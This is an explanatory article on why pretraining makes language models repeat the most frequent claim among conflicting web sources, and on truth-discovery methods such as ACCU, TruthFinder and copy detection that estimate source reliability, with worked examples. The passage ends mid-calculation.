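# Estimating source reliability in pretraining corpora to make language models more truthful

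## What a language model learns when its sources disagree

A language model is a program that takes the start of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Repeated draws from those probabilities produce new text. The probabilities come mostly from pretraining, the long first stage of training. In this stage, the program works through a huge collection of documents, called the pretraining corpus, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each token from the ones before it.

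Most of a corpus comes from the web. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, and add code repositories and digitized books, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) puts the archive at more than 10 pebibytes (about 11 million gigabytes), with a new crawl, typically of over two billion pages, added roughly once a month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the typical size of a training set as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. It lists Blogspot, Wikipedia, eBay, the European Union's site and the fan-wiki host Fandom among the most frequent domains in the crawl. Developers filter all this before use, mainly to remove duplicate pages, leftover markup and offensive material, but none of these filters tests whether a page is accurate.

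*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reports that the top Google results for the height of Mount Everest included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The most frequent figure was 29,035, while the survey takes Wikipedia's 29,029 as correct. A person can check who published each number, but in pretraining no label marks which page to believe. How the model handles the disagreement follows from the mathematics of its training.

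### Sources, claims and accuracy

Three terms from database research are useful here. A data item is a question that sources may answer differently, such as the height of Everest or a person's birthplace. A claim is one value that a source gives for a data item, such as "29,035 feet" or "Wales". A source is anything that receives a single reliability score, such as a web page, a website, an author or a dataset.

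Whether a source is defined as a single web page or a whole site affects how well its reliability can be estimated. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, a Google study that scored websites by the accuracy of their facts, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) found more than a billion pages from which their software could extract only one claim each. That was hardly enough to judge a page by, so they pooled such pages with others from the same site. But pooling can hide differences within a large site, which may be more accurate on some subjects than on others.

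Source accuracy is the probability that a claim made by a source is true. It counts only the claims the source makes, so a page with three correct facts isn't penalized for being short. Accuracy is separate from popularity. Dong and colleagues point out that gossip sites mostly have high PageRank, Google's score for how heavily other pages link to a page, though few people would call them reliable.

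### Why the common answer wins

Training scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that pretraining minimizes as

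$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat{p}(x)\right]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of text in the corpus and $\hat{p}$ is the model. The formula refers to text and to nothing outside it.

Suppose that 100 pages answer the same question, and that nothing before the answer distinguishes one page from another. Seventy give the same false answer and thirty give the true one. Let $q$ be the probability that the model puts on the false answer, with the rest on the true one. Its average loss is

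$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.61. A model that split its probability evenly would have a loss of 0.69. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 3.23, because its loss on each of the seventy false pages would be 4.6. Further training would push that model towards $q = 0.7$.

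The same holds for any number of answers. Expected loss equals the entropy of the corpus distribution, which the model cannot change, plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The penalty is zero only when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training text, which is called frequency matching.

The answer a user then sees depends on how the software picks tokens. If it samples from the probabilities, the false answer appears seven times in ten. If it always takes the most probable token, the false answer appears every time. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the classic view of language models, in which the most frequent statement is the most likely output, whether or not it is true.

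Trained models come fairly close to splitting probability evenly between two contradictory answers. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) wrote biographies for 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that contradicted the first about a university or an employer. For instance, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. After further training on these texts, GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, with the remainder going to other tokens. The two probabilities were just as close in the three other models. Models that had seen only one biography per person gave its answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.66. Rewording the prompt often changed which of the two contradictory answers was more probable. In about half of the contradictory cases for GPT-2 XL, and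 about two thirds for the other models, each answer was the more probable one under at least one of five phrasings.

When sources split unevenly, the model favors the more common answer. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained very small models on mathematics problems, some solved correctly and the rest by one consistent false rule. When correct and false solutions were equally common, the models ranked the correct one higher in 47% of pairs. With 30% correct and 70% false, this fell to 15%. These figures measure which solution ranks higher, not how much probability each receives, so they support the direction of the 70/30 calculation but don't confirm the 0.7. They also come from errors that agree with one another, as the seventy pages do.

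Kalai and colleagues give a general reason to expect such results. If scaling up the probabilities of a whole group of likely outputs would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum, because even a modestly flexible model can make that adjustment. They call a model calibrated when its probabilities match the corpus in this way. In the 70/30 case, the model's probabilities match the split among pages but are wrong as estimates of what is true.

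Chatbots have also gone through post-training, a second stage that refines the model, often with ratings from people or other models. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this stage reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The ratings add judgments that have to come from outside the corpus.

### What context changes

The 70/30 result depends on the pages being indistinguishable. Real pages differ in spelling, tone and subject, and a model that can work out what kind of page it is continuing can predict the answer better. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this out for a simplified corpus with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Write $c$ for the text so far, $a$ for a possible next token, and $W$ and $R$ for the two sources. Then

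$$P(a \mid c) = P(W \mid c)\,P(a \mid W, c) + P(R \mid c)\,P(a \mid R, c)$$

Each source's contribution to a token's probability is the probability that the text comes from that source, given the text so far, multiplied by the probability of the token in text from that source.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of the 100 pages come from reference works, 24 with the true answer and 6 with the false one. The other 70 come from forums, 6 with the true answer and 64 with the false one. The totals are still 30 true and 70 false, so without any clue to the source, the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.086 = 0.30, as before. If the preceding text makes a reference work 90% likely, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.086 = 0.73. Training also favours picking up such clues, because a model that always identified the source would have an average loss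 of 0.35 instead of 0.61.

The model is still matching frequencies, but now within each kind of source. It predicts the contents of reference works better, but the loss does not mark them as more trustworthy than other sources. The gain also depends on the prompt. Castillo and colleagues warn that a few Reddit-like sentences could put a model into a "Reddit mode", and a question written like a forum post could similarly elicit the forum's answer.

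No source is right about everything, so to form a general notion of truth, a model would have to connect sources that are each right about different subjects. Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model can do this when those sources share features it can recognize, such as a formal style. If the reliable sources in a corpus shared no such features, the hypothesis predicts that the model would not form a general notion of truth.

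### Three kinds of falsehood

Source reliability bears mainly on one kind of false statement from a model, the kind that repeats a falsehood already in the corpus. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, web data contains both a false claim from the site InfoWars that contaminants in COVID vaccines can trigger cancer and statements from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe. Because the sources disagree, scoring the reliability of each one could, at least in principle, change which answer the model gives.

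Models also produce falsehoods that no source published, and scoring sources cannot catch these. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their first author, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, though his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model will produce false facts of this arbitrary sort even if its corpus has no errors, at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

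A model can also state a falsehood while its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, contain the true answer. Joshi and colleagues trained a small model on equations from simulated authors, some mostly truthful and some mostly not. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. They then fitted probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input. For both kinds of author, one probe recovered the true answer with 92 to 100% accuracy and another recovered the false answer with 79 to 96% accuracy. Both probes were far more accurate than those for unrelated control answers. The model apparently computes both answers and outputs the one that suits the author.

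That is a four-layer toy model, and a model can have two answers available without representing either as false. If large models work similarly, their problem is choosing between answers they already have. An internal truth signal would help, meaning a feature of the activations that separates true from false statements and also affects the output. Whether information about sources can help create such a signal is a separate question from whether it can correct a particular claim.

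### What counts as true

Researchers use different standards for calling an answer true. Dong and colleagues define a correct value as one "consistent with the real world", but they could not check 2.8 billion extracted claims by hand, so they used Freebase, a large database of facts, as an outside estimate of correctness. Reference facts are facts that a study takes as already known and uses to start or check its reliability estimates. Joshi and colleagues instead count text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in the field accept. Krestnikov counts correct mathematics as true or, in the experiments on encyclopedia text, factually accurate Wikipedia paragraphs.

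Agreement with the majority of the training data is a much weaker standard. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B on made-up biographies that opened with the names of made-up newspapers, which were split into two groups. For some people, additional biographies with no newspaper attached supported one group more often than the other. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group, and the two conflicted. The model leaned towards the group that had more support elsewhere, and leaned more strongly as the support grew more lopsided. With equal support, the preference stayed near one half.

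This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that models can learn source reliability unaided, because the model applied a source's record to new data items. But all the people in the biographies were fictional, so the model could learn only how well sources agreed, not whether they were accurate. In a further test, the same researchers reversed the model's usual preference for newspaper style over novel style, with nine neutral biographies supporting the novel's version for every one that supported the newspaper's.

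The standard used to judge answers can decide whether a method seems to work. If the standard is the majority of the corpus, the false answer in the 70/30 example counts as correct and the model needs no repair. A knowledge base would reveal the error if it had a correct entry for the item. Experts would reveal it on questions within their expertise, but they are easier to find for vaccines than for the birthplaces of minor politicians. A method that only strengthens agreement with the majority will improve scores on any test where the majority happens to be right, but it will make the model worse on the questions where frequency matching was already failing.

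Truth discovery, the database technique of estimating true values and source accuracies together from conflicting claims, also starts from agreement, but it gives some sources more weight than others. A plain vote on Everest's height returns 29,035 feet, while a vote weighted by how often each site is right about other things might return 29,029. Those weights come largely or wholly from the same contradictory pages that produced the wrong answer in the plain vote. Can reliability estimated this way move a language model from the most common answer to the true one?

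## Estimating facts and source accuracy together

The simplest way to settle a dispute between sources is majority voting, which accepts the claim that the most sources make. Voting needs no information about the sources. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava prove in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) that the most common claim is the most likely to be true when all sources are equally accurate, none copies another, and every wrong answer to a question is equally likely. This holds even if the sources are wrong more than half the time, as long as they give the true answer more often than any particular false one.

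Real sources differ in accuracy, but voting gives them all equal weight. In *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) call voting "stateless" because it carries no information from one question to the next. A source that was wrong on a hundred questions still gets a full vote on the next one. Voting also has to break ties at random and can never select a minority answer.

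A weighted vote would fix this if we knew the weights, but estimating them is circular. A source is accurate if its claims are true, and the best evidence that a claim is true is that accurate sources make it. Truth discovery methods start with a guess about either source accuracy or which claims are true, use it to estimate the other, and repeat until the estimates stabilize. This can work because sources answer some of the same questions, so a source that agrees with the rest on easy questions gets more weight on hard ones.

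### The ACCU model

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives a compact version of this idea called ACCU. Their 2009 paper uses the same name for a fuller model that also detects copying. The compact version assumes that each data item has one true value and $n$ false ones, and that sources make their claims independently. In this model, a source $S$ with accuracy $A(S)$ gives the true value with probability $A(S)$ and each false value with probability $(1-A(S))/n$.

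Suppose that $v$ is the true value of a data item. Write $\mathcal{S}_v$ for the sources that claim $v$, and $\Psi$ for the whole pattern of claims about the item. The probability of that pattern is

$$P(\Psi \mid v \text{ true}) = \prod_{S \in \mathcal{S}_v} A(S) \prod_{S \notin \mathcal{S}_v} \frac{1-A(S)}{n}$$

where the second product covers the sources that claim something else. Before looking at the claims, ACCU treats all $n+1$ values as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that $v$ is true:

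$$P(v) = \frac{\prod_{S \in \mathcal{S}_v} \frac{nA(S)}{1-A(S)}}{\sum_{u} \prod_{S \in \mathcal{S}_u} \frac{nA(S)}{1-A(S)}}$$

The sum runs over all $n+1$ possible values. A value that no source claims contributes 1.

Taking logarithms turns the products into a weighted vote. Each source adds

$$w(S) = \ln \frac{nA(S)}{1-A(S)}$$

to the score of the value it claims, and the value with the highest score wins. A source that picks blindly among the $n+1$ values has an accuracy of $1/(n+1)$ and a weight of zero. Below that accuracy the weight is negative, so the source's support counts against a claim. Dong and colleagues mostly set such sources aside, though Li and colleagues cite work arguing that only a random guesser is useless, since a source that is reliably wrong at least helps to rule answers out.

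The number of possible false values, $n$, strongly affects how much agreement between sources counts. With $n = 5$, a source with 0.97 accuracy has a weight of 5.1 and a source with 0.6 accuracy has a weight of 2.0, so the better source outweighs two of the weaker ones but not three. Raising $n$ to 100 adds 3.0 to every weight, and two weaker sources then outweigh the better one. When there are many possible wrong answers, independent sources rarely choose the same one by chance, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

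In the earlier example of 100 pages, 70 gave a false answer and 30 gave the true one. Suppose the 70 pages come from independent sources with an accuracy of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, the 30 pages win if their sources have an accuracy above about 0.90 when $n = 5$, or above about 0.998 when $n = 100$. A weighted vote can therefore overturn a majority, but only if the minority's sources are much more accurate. How much more accurate they must be depends on $n$, which somebody has to choose.

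The other half of ACCU updates the accuracies. If $V(S)$ is the set of claims that a source makes, its new accuracy is the average probability of those claims:

$$A(S) = \frac{1}{|V(S)|} \sum_{v \in V(S)} P(v)$$

A source gets only partial credit for stating a value that is just slightly more probable than the alternatives. The full procedure starts by giving every source the same accuracy. It then computes the probabilities of all values, updates the accuracies, and repeats these two steps until the accuracies stop changing.

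### A worked example

Dong and colleagues illustrate the model with claims about where five database researchers worked. Only the first source is right about all five.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW |

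Voting gets four of the five right but ties on Carey, for whom the sources name three different employers. Now suppose that the sources' accuracies are 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 and that $n = 5$. The values of $nA/(1-A)$ are 161.67, 7.5 and 3.33. There are six possible employers in all, so the three that no source named contribute 1 each. The probability of UCI is then

$$P(\text{UCI}) = \frac{161.67}{161.67 + 7.5 + 3.33 + 3} = \frac{161.67}{175.5} \approx 0.92$$

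AT&T gets 0.04 and BEA 0.02. (The paper prints 0.9 for UCI, using rounded intermediate scores that do not match its own formula.)

The example takes the accuracies as given, but the loop can recover them from the table of claims alone. Here every source starts at 0.8:

| Round | Probability of UCI | Accuracy of Source 1 | Accuracy of Source 2 | Accuracy of Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
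| 2 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

In the first round, the three claims about Carey tie. But Source 1 agreed with the majority on all four of the other researchers, Source 2 on three and Source 3 on two, so from the second round on, Source 1's claim about Carey scores highest. The loop's estimates come close to the true accuracies of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, although it is given no correct answers.

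If the loop continues, Source 1's estimated accuracy keeps rising towards 1. Five claims would not justify that much confidence even if someone had checked all of them. The estimate keeps rising because each round uses the previous round's conclusions as evidence, and no two sources in this table agree on an answer that contradicts Source 1.

The gain is smaller on real data. Dong and colleagues collected 24,364 author lists for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. Voting gave the right list for 71% of the checked books and ACCU for 79%. For the 46 stores that listed more than ten of the checked books, ACCU's estimates of accuracy averaged 62%, while the stores' actual accuracy averaged 54%. A likely reason is that stores often made the same mistake, which ACCU then counted as correct. Of the 34 errors counted in the voting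 results, 23 were missing authors, and many stores can easily omit the same co-author.

### What related methods change

Dawid and Skene (1979) used this loop in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the correct entries. EM, or expectation–maximization, alternates between estimating the true answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers. When no source copies another, ACCU's two updates are exactly these steps for its own simpler model.

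Dawid and Skene's model gives each observer a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy. For every possible true answer, the table lists the probability of each answer the observer might give. With six possible answers, the table has 30 free numbers, compared with one in ACCU. The table can show, for example, that a doctor often records moderately ill patients as healthy but rarely makes the opposite mistake. The model requires every item to have the same list of possible answers, so it suits medical grades and the labels that crowd workers attach to data. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, includes it in its software for combining workers' responses. The model is a poor fit for web facts because one item may be a birthplace and the next the height of a mountain.

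TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues published in 2008, applied the loop to conflicting websites. According to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014), it treats a claim as false only if every source that makes it is wrong. Before some later adjustments, the probability that the claim is true is therefore $1 - \prod (1 - A(S))$, with the product taken over those sources. This ignores the sources that say something else. In Carey's case it gives 0.97 for UCI, 0.6 for AT&T and 0.4 for BEA, which add up to 1.97 although only one of them can be right. TruthFinder needs a damping factor to lower such figures, whereas ACCU's probabilities add up to 1 by construction.

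TruthFinder's more lasting idea is that similar claims support one another. If one source gives a patient's height as 175 cm and another gives 176 cm, each figure makes the other more believable, but neither lends much support to a claim of 185 cm. Support can also be one-way. If one store lists two of a book's authors and another lists those two and a third, the shorter list lends some support to the longer one, but the longer list does not support the shorter one.

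ACCU and TruthFinder both look for a single true value, but many data items have several. Zhao and colleagues built the Latent Truth Model for such items. Their example has three sources for the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDB lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint. Netflix lists only Radcliffe. An invented site, BadSource.com, lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. Grint and Depp have one vote each, so any voting threshold that accepts Grint also accepts Depp.

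The Latent Truth Model treats each actor as a separate true-or-false question, and it counts an omission as a "no" if the source lists anyone else in the film. It gives each source two scores: sensitivity, the share of true values that the source includes, and specificity, the share of false values that it leaves out. Netflix has a sensitivity of 1/3 and a specificity of 1, while BadSource.com has 2/3 and 0. Both sites are right about half of these four actors, so a single accuracy score would not distinguish them. With two scores, the model can give little weight both to Netflix's omission of Grint and to BadSource.com's inclusion of Depp.

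To estimate all this, the model labels every value true or false at random, then goes through the values many times. Each time it reaches a value, it draws a new label, with odds that depend on how accurate the sources that include or omit the value appear to be on all the other values. It averages the labels over many passes to get the probability that the value is true. After Zhao and colleagues cleaned the data and split the author lists into single authors, a version that reuses source scores learned earlier correctly classified 99.5% of the book–author pairs for 100 hand-checked books. Items with several true values remained hard in general, and five years later *SmartMTD* (2017) still described the problem as "far from being solved".

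Other methods deal with numbers. Exact matching makes 29,029 and 29,035 feet as different as 29,029 and 5. CRH, a framework that Li and colleagues summarize, measures the distance between each claim $v_o^s$ and the estimated truth $v_o^*$, and looks for the truths and source weights that minimize

$$\sum_{o} \sum_{s} w_s \, d(v_o^s, v_o^*)$$

where $o$ ranges over data items and $s$ over sources. The weights need some constraint, since setting them all to zero would otherwise minimize the sum. For categories such as birthplaces, $d$ can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the best estimate is then the winner of a weighted vote. For numbers, $d$ can be the squared difference, and the best estimate is a weighted average. Because all types of data share one set of weights, a site's record on dates can affect how far to trust its heights. Averages have an odd side effect. If sources with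 weights of 1, 1 and 3 give Everest's height as 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet, the estimate is 29,025 feet, which none of them published.

None of these models can reliably estimate the accuracy of a source with only one or two claims, which is all most web pages have. A source with three correct claims out of three gets an accuracy of 1, higher than a site with 95 correct out of 100. But three claims are weak evidence. The lower end of a one-sided 95% binomial confidence interval is about 0.37 for the small source and 0.90 for the large one. CATD, another method in Li and colleagues' survey, uses a confidence interval for each source's reliability instead of a single estimate. The Latent Truth Model gets a similar effect by adding imaginary past claims to each source's record, so that a few real claims cannot change the source's scores much.

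### Recovering accuracy from agreement

It may seem surprising that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. The simplest case shows why it can. Take three sources that answer the same yes-or-no questions, make errors independently, and are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of questions on which sources $i$ and $j$ agree, then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2A_i - 1)(2A_j - 1)$$

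and combining the three pairs gives

$$(2A_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.64, so $2A_1 - 1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the accuracy of source 1 is either 0.9 or 0.1. The agreement rates are not enough to determine which is correct, because three sources with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 agree exactly as often as three with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

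Every method has to rule out the second solution by assumption. ACCU starts all sources at a high accuracy and assumes that they do better than chance. Zhao and colleagues set their model to expect few false positives, and warn that otherwise it "could flip every truth while still achieving high likelihood". The assumption is reasonable for most subjects, but it leads to the wrong answer where most sources share a false belief.

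The formula also assumes that the sources make errors independently. If sources 1 and 2 share some of their mistakes, so that they agree on 84% of questions instead of 74%, the estimate for Source 1 rises from 0.9 to 0.98 even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Copying is the most obvious cause of shared mistakes, but two sites can also rely on the same outdated reference book.

Even honest, independent sources may not provide enough information. Li and colleagues introduce truth discovery with three sources that disagree about where six politicians were born:

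| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

The survey uses this example, in which Source 2 is right about every person, to show that truth discovery can choose Hawaii for Obama even though two of the three sources say Kenya. The claims alone do not support that result, because Sources 2 and 3 have the same pattern of agreement. They agree with each other on three people, and each gives an answer for Gandhi that no other source gives. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama. A method that starts with equal weights has to treat Washington and Obama alike, so it can return Virginia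 and Kenya, or Maryland and Hawaii. It can return Virginia and Hawaii only by luck, for example if it breaks the tie over Gandhi at random and chooses Porbandar.

Fixing one known fact removes the ambiguity. With Washington's birthplace set to Virginia, $n = 5$ and starting accuracies of 0.8, ACCU selects Kenya as Obama's birthplace for three rounds, then switches to Hawaii in the fourth, when it has all six birthplaces right. Source 3's estimated accuracy falls slightly because of its claim about Washington, which reduces the weight of its claims about Gandhi and Obama, and the effect grows with each round. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers improved results in the studies they reviewed.

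ACCU also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the $n$ false values. Suppose one of five false values accounts for 80% of errors and the others for 5% each. Two sources that are both wrong then agree 65% of the time, but under ACCU's assumption, the rate would be 20%. When a source with an accuracy of 0.6 claims the popular false value, that value's odds relative to the true value should be multiplied by 0.6/0.32, or about 1.9. ACCU multiplies them by 7.5. The 2009 paper describes an extension that replaces the even spread with a more realistic one, but using it requires knowing roughly how errors are distributed. In the paper's experiments, the models still worked well on artificial data that broke some of their assumptions.

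Most methods also assume that a source is equally accurate on every data item. A baseball site that makes claims about medicine violates this assumption, so some researchers score each source separately for each subject. Each score is then based on fewer claims, which makes the problem of small sources worse.

There are only partial guarantees that the loop will converge. Because ACCU without copying is a form of EM, no round can make the observed claims less likely under the model. The loop can still stop at a local optimum, and values that fit the claims well may be false. Dong and colleagues prove that with copy detection and equal accuracies for all sources, the procedure finishes within $2ln_0$ rounds, where $l$ is the number of data items and $n_0$ is the largest number of values claimed for any one of them. When accuracies also vary, the answers can oscillate, and the program stops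 when it detects this. In 2015 Li and colleagues still listed convergence and bounds on the final error as open questions.

### When voting does as well

Waguih and Berti-Équille tested how much these methods improve on voting. They rewrote 12 algorithms in one programming language, including TruthFinder, the Latent Truth Model, and ACCU with and without copying. They first generated 9,120 artificial data sets, each with 50 sources and 1,000 data items. They therefore knew every true answer and could control how many items each source covered, how often it was right, and how many different values the sources gave for each item.

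Voting did as well as the other methods in two conditions. When most sources were accurate, nearly every algorithm scored close to 1, leaving little room for improvement. When true claims were scattered at random among the sources, weighting sources could not help because no source had a consistent record of accuracy. The algorithms scored within 2 percentage points of each other in that condition, and all of them got worse as the number of competing values grew.

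The methods performed differently when a few good sources faced many bad ones. In one scenario, 80% of sources were always wrong and 20% were always right. Most algorithms did worse than random guessing when sources gave only a few different values per item. They improved as the number of values rose, because the bad sources were split among more false answers. Several then beat voting, with a method called SimpleLCA first and ACCU without copying second. If all 50 sources answer a question with only two candidate answers, the 40 bad sources all give the same false one. If there are 19 false answers, each gets about two sources, while the true answer gets ten.

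In another scenario, sources ranged from always wrong to always right. None of the 12 algorithms was reliable there, which the researchers call bad news because online sources may well vary in that way.

They then ran the algorithms on five real data sets. Precision here is the share of claims labelled true that were actually true, so the figures for books can't be compared with the 71% and 79% above, which are based on complete author lists.

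| Data set | Sources | Voting | ACCU without copying | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 877 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 (MLE) |
| Flight times and gates | 38 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.91 (ACCU with copying) |
| Weather | 16 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 (TruthFinder) |
| City populations | 4,264 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 (ACCU without copying) |
| Biographies | 771,132 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 (2-Estimates) |

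The best algorithm for each data set beat voting by 0.03 on average, and no algorithm was best twice. This margin overstates the gain to expect in practice, because nobody knows in advance which algorithm will do best. MLE, a method for yes-or-no reports, got the perfect score on books using a reformatted version of the data, but its specificity was zero, meaning it correctly rejected no false claims. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues later built VERA, a system that combines several methods, because they held that no single one suits every case.

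These results may be somewhat unfair to the more complex algorithms. The researchers chose the settings that worked best on the book data and report that these settings were not the best for the other data. The Latent Truth Model had the lowest precision on the books, 0.86, although Zhao and colleagues had found it nearly perfect on their own version of the same collection. The answer keys were also sparse, and for biographies the researchers could check only 2,626 values, or 0.07% of the data. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares 12 methods on artificial data and finds that such sparse answer keys bias the evaluation.

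Size is a separate obstacle to applying these methods to a pretraining corpus. With more than 5,000 sources, three of the algorithms multiplied so many small probabilities that the computer rounded the results to zero. Using logarithms would avoid this. The versions that detect copying compare every pair of sources, and they exceeded the experiment's time or memory limits on the biographies. Voting processed the same data in about three seconds, and ACCU without copy detection took 81 seconds.

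The only large gain came on the flight data, and it required both weighting sources by accuracy and detecting copying. Plain voting scored 0.82. ACCU without copy detection scored 0.79, and a model that detected copying but treated all sources as equally accurate only matched voting. ACCU with both features scored 0.91.

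## Detecting copied claims

When one site copies another, counting each site as a vote for a claim can count a single mistake several times. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille and colleagues describe two false reports that spread across web sources, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a story that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

Dong and colleagues show how copying affects voting by adding two sources to their table of researchers' employers. Source 4 copies everything from Source 3. Source 5 also copies from Source 3, but introduces its own error about Stonebraker's employer.

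| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 (all true) | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

With three sources, voting is right about four researchers and tied on Carey, but with five it is wrong about Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Weighting sources by accuracy can't fix this, because Sources 3 and 4 agree with the majority on every researcher and so appear to be the most accurate of the five.

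### Shared mistakes as evidence

Agreement alone does not prove copying. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three researchers because both are right about them. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake. This is why a teacher suspects copying when two exam papers have identical wrong answers.

Dong and colleagues turn this into probabilities. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the accuracies of two sources, $n$ the number of false values for each data item, and $c$ the copy rate, which is the share of a copier's claims that it takes from the other source. The copier makes its remaining claims independently. For any one data item, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

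| Outcome | Sources are independent | Source 2 copies from Source 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same true value | $P_t = A_1 A_2$ | $cA_1 + (1-c)P_t$ |
| Same false value | $P_f = (1-A_1)(1-A_2)/n$ | $c(1-A_1) + (1-c)P_f$ |
| Different values | $P_d = 1 - P_t - P_f$ | $(1-c)P_d$ |

Suppose the sources share $k_t$ true values and $k_f$ false ones, and differ on $k_d$ items. Under independence, the probability of this record, $\Phi$, is $P_t^{k_t} P_f^{k_f} P_d^{k_d}$. The probability under copying has the same form but uses the right-hand column. If $\alpha$ is the prior probability that the sources are independent, and copying is equally likely in either direction, Bayes' rule gives

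$$P(\text{indep.} \mid \Phi) = \frac{\alpha\, P(\Phi \mid \text{indep.})}{\alpha\, P(\Phi \mid \text{indep.}) + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\left[P(\Phi \mid 1 \to 2) + P(\Phi \mid 2 \to 1)\right]}$$

where $1 \to 2$ means that Source 1 copies from Source 2.

Dividing the right-hand column of the table by the middle one gives the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds of copying. If Source 2 is the copier, this factor is $1-c+c/A_2$ for a shared true value, $1-c+cn/(1-A_2)$ for a shared false value, and $1-c$ for a disagreement. With a copy rate of $c=0.8$, $n=5$ false values and an accuracy of $A_2=0.8$, the factors are 1.2, 20.2 and 0.2, so one shared false value is stronger evidence of copying than 16 shared true values.

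The factors depend on the accuracy of the supposed copier, so they also give some evidence of which source copied the other. A shared mistake suggests that the more accurate source is the copier, because it would rarely have made the mistake by itself. If the shared claim is true, the less accurate source is the likelier copier, though this evidence is weaker.

### Two pairs from the table

Take a prior of 0.5, five false values and a copy rate of 0.8. Sources 1 and 2, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.6, share three true values and differ on two items. If Source 2 is the copier, each shared value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.53 and each disagreement by 0.2, for a total of $1.53^3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.144$. If Source 1 is the copier, the total is 0.043. The probability of independence is then

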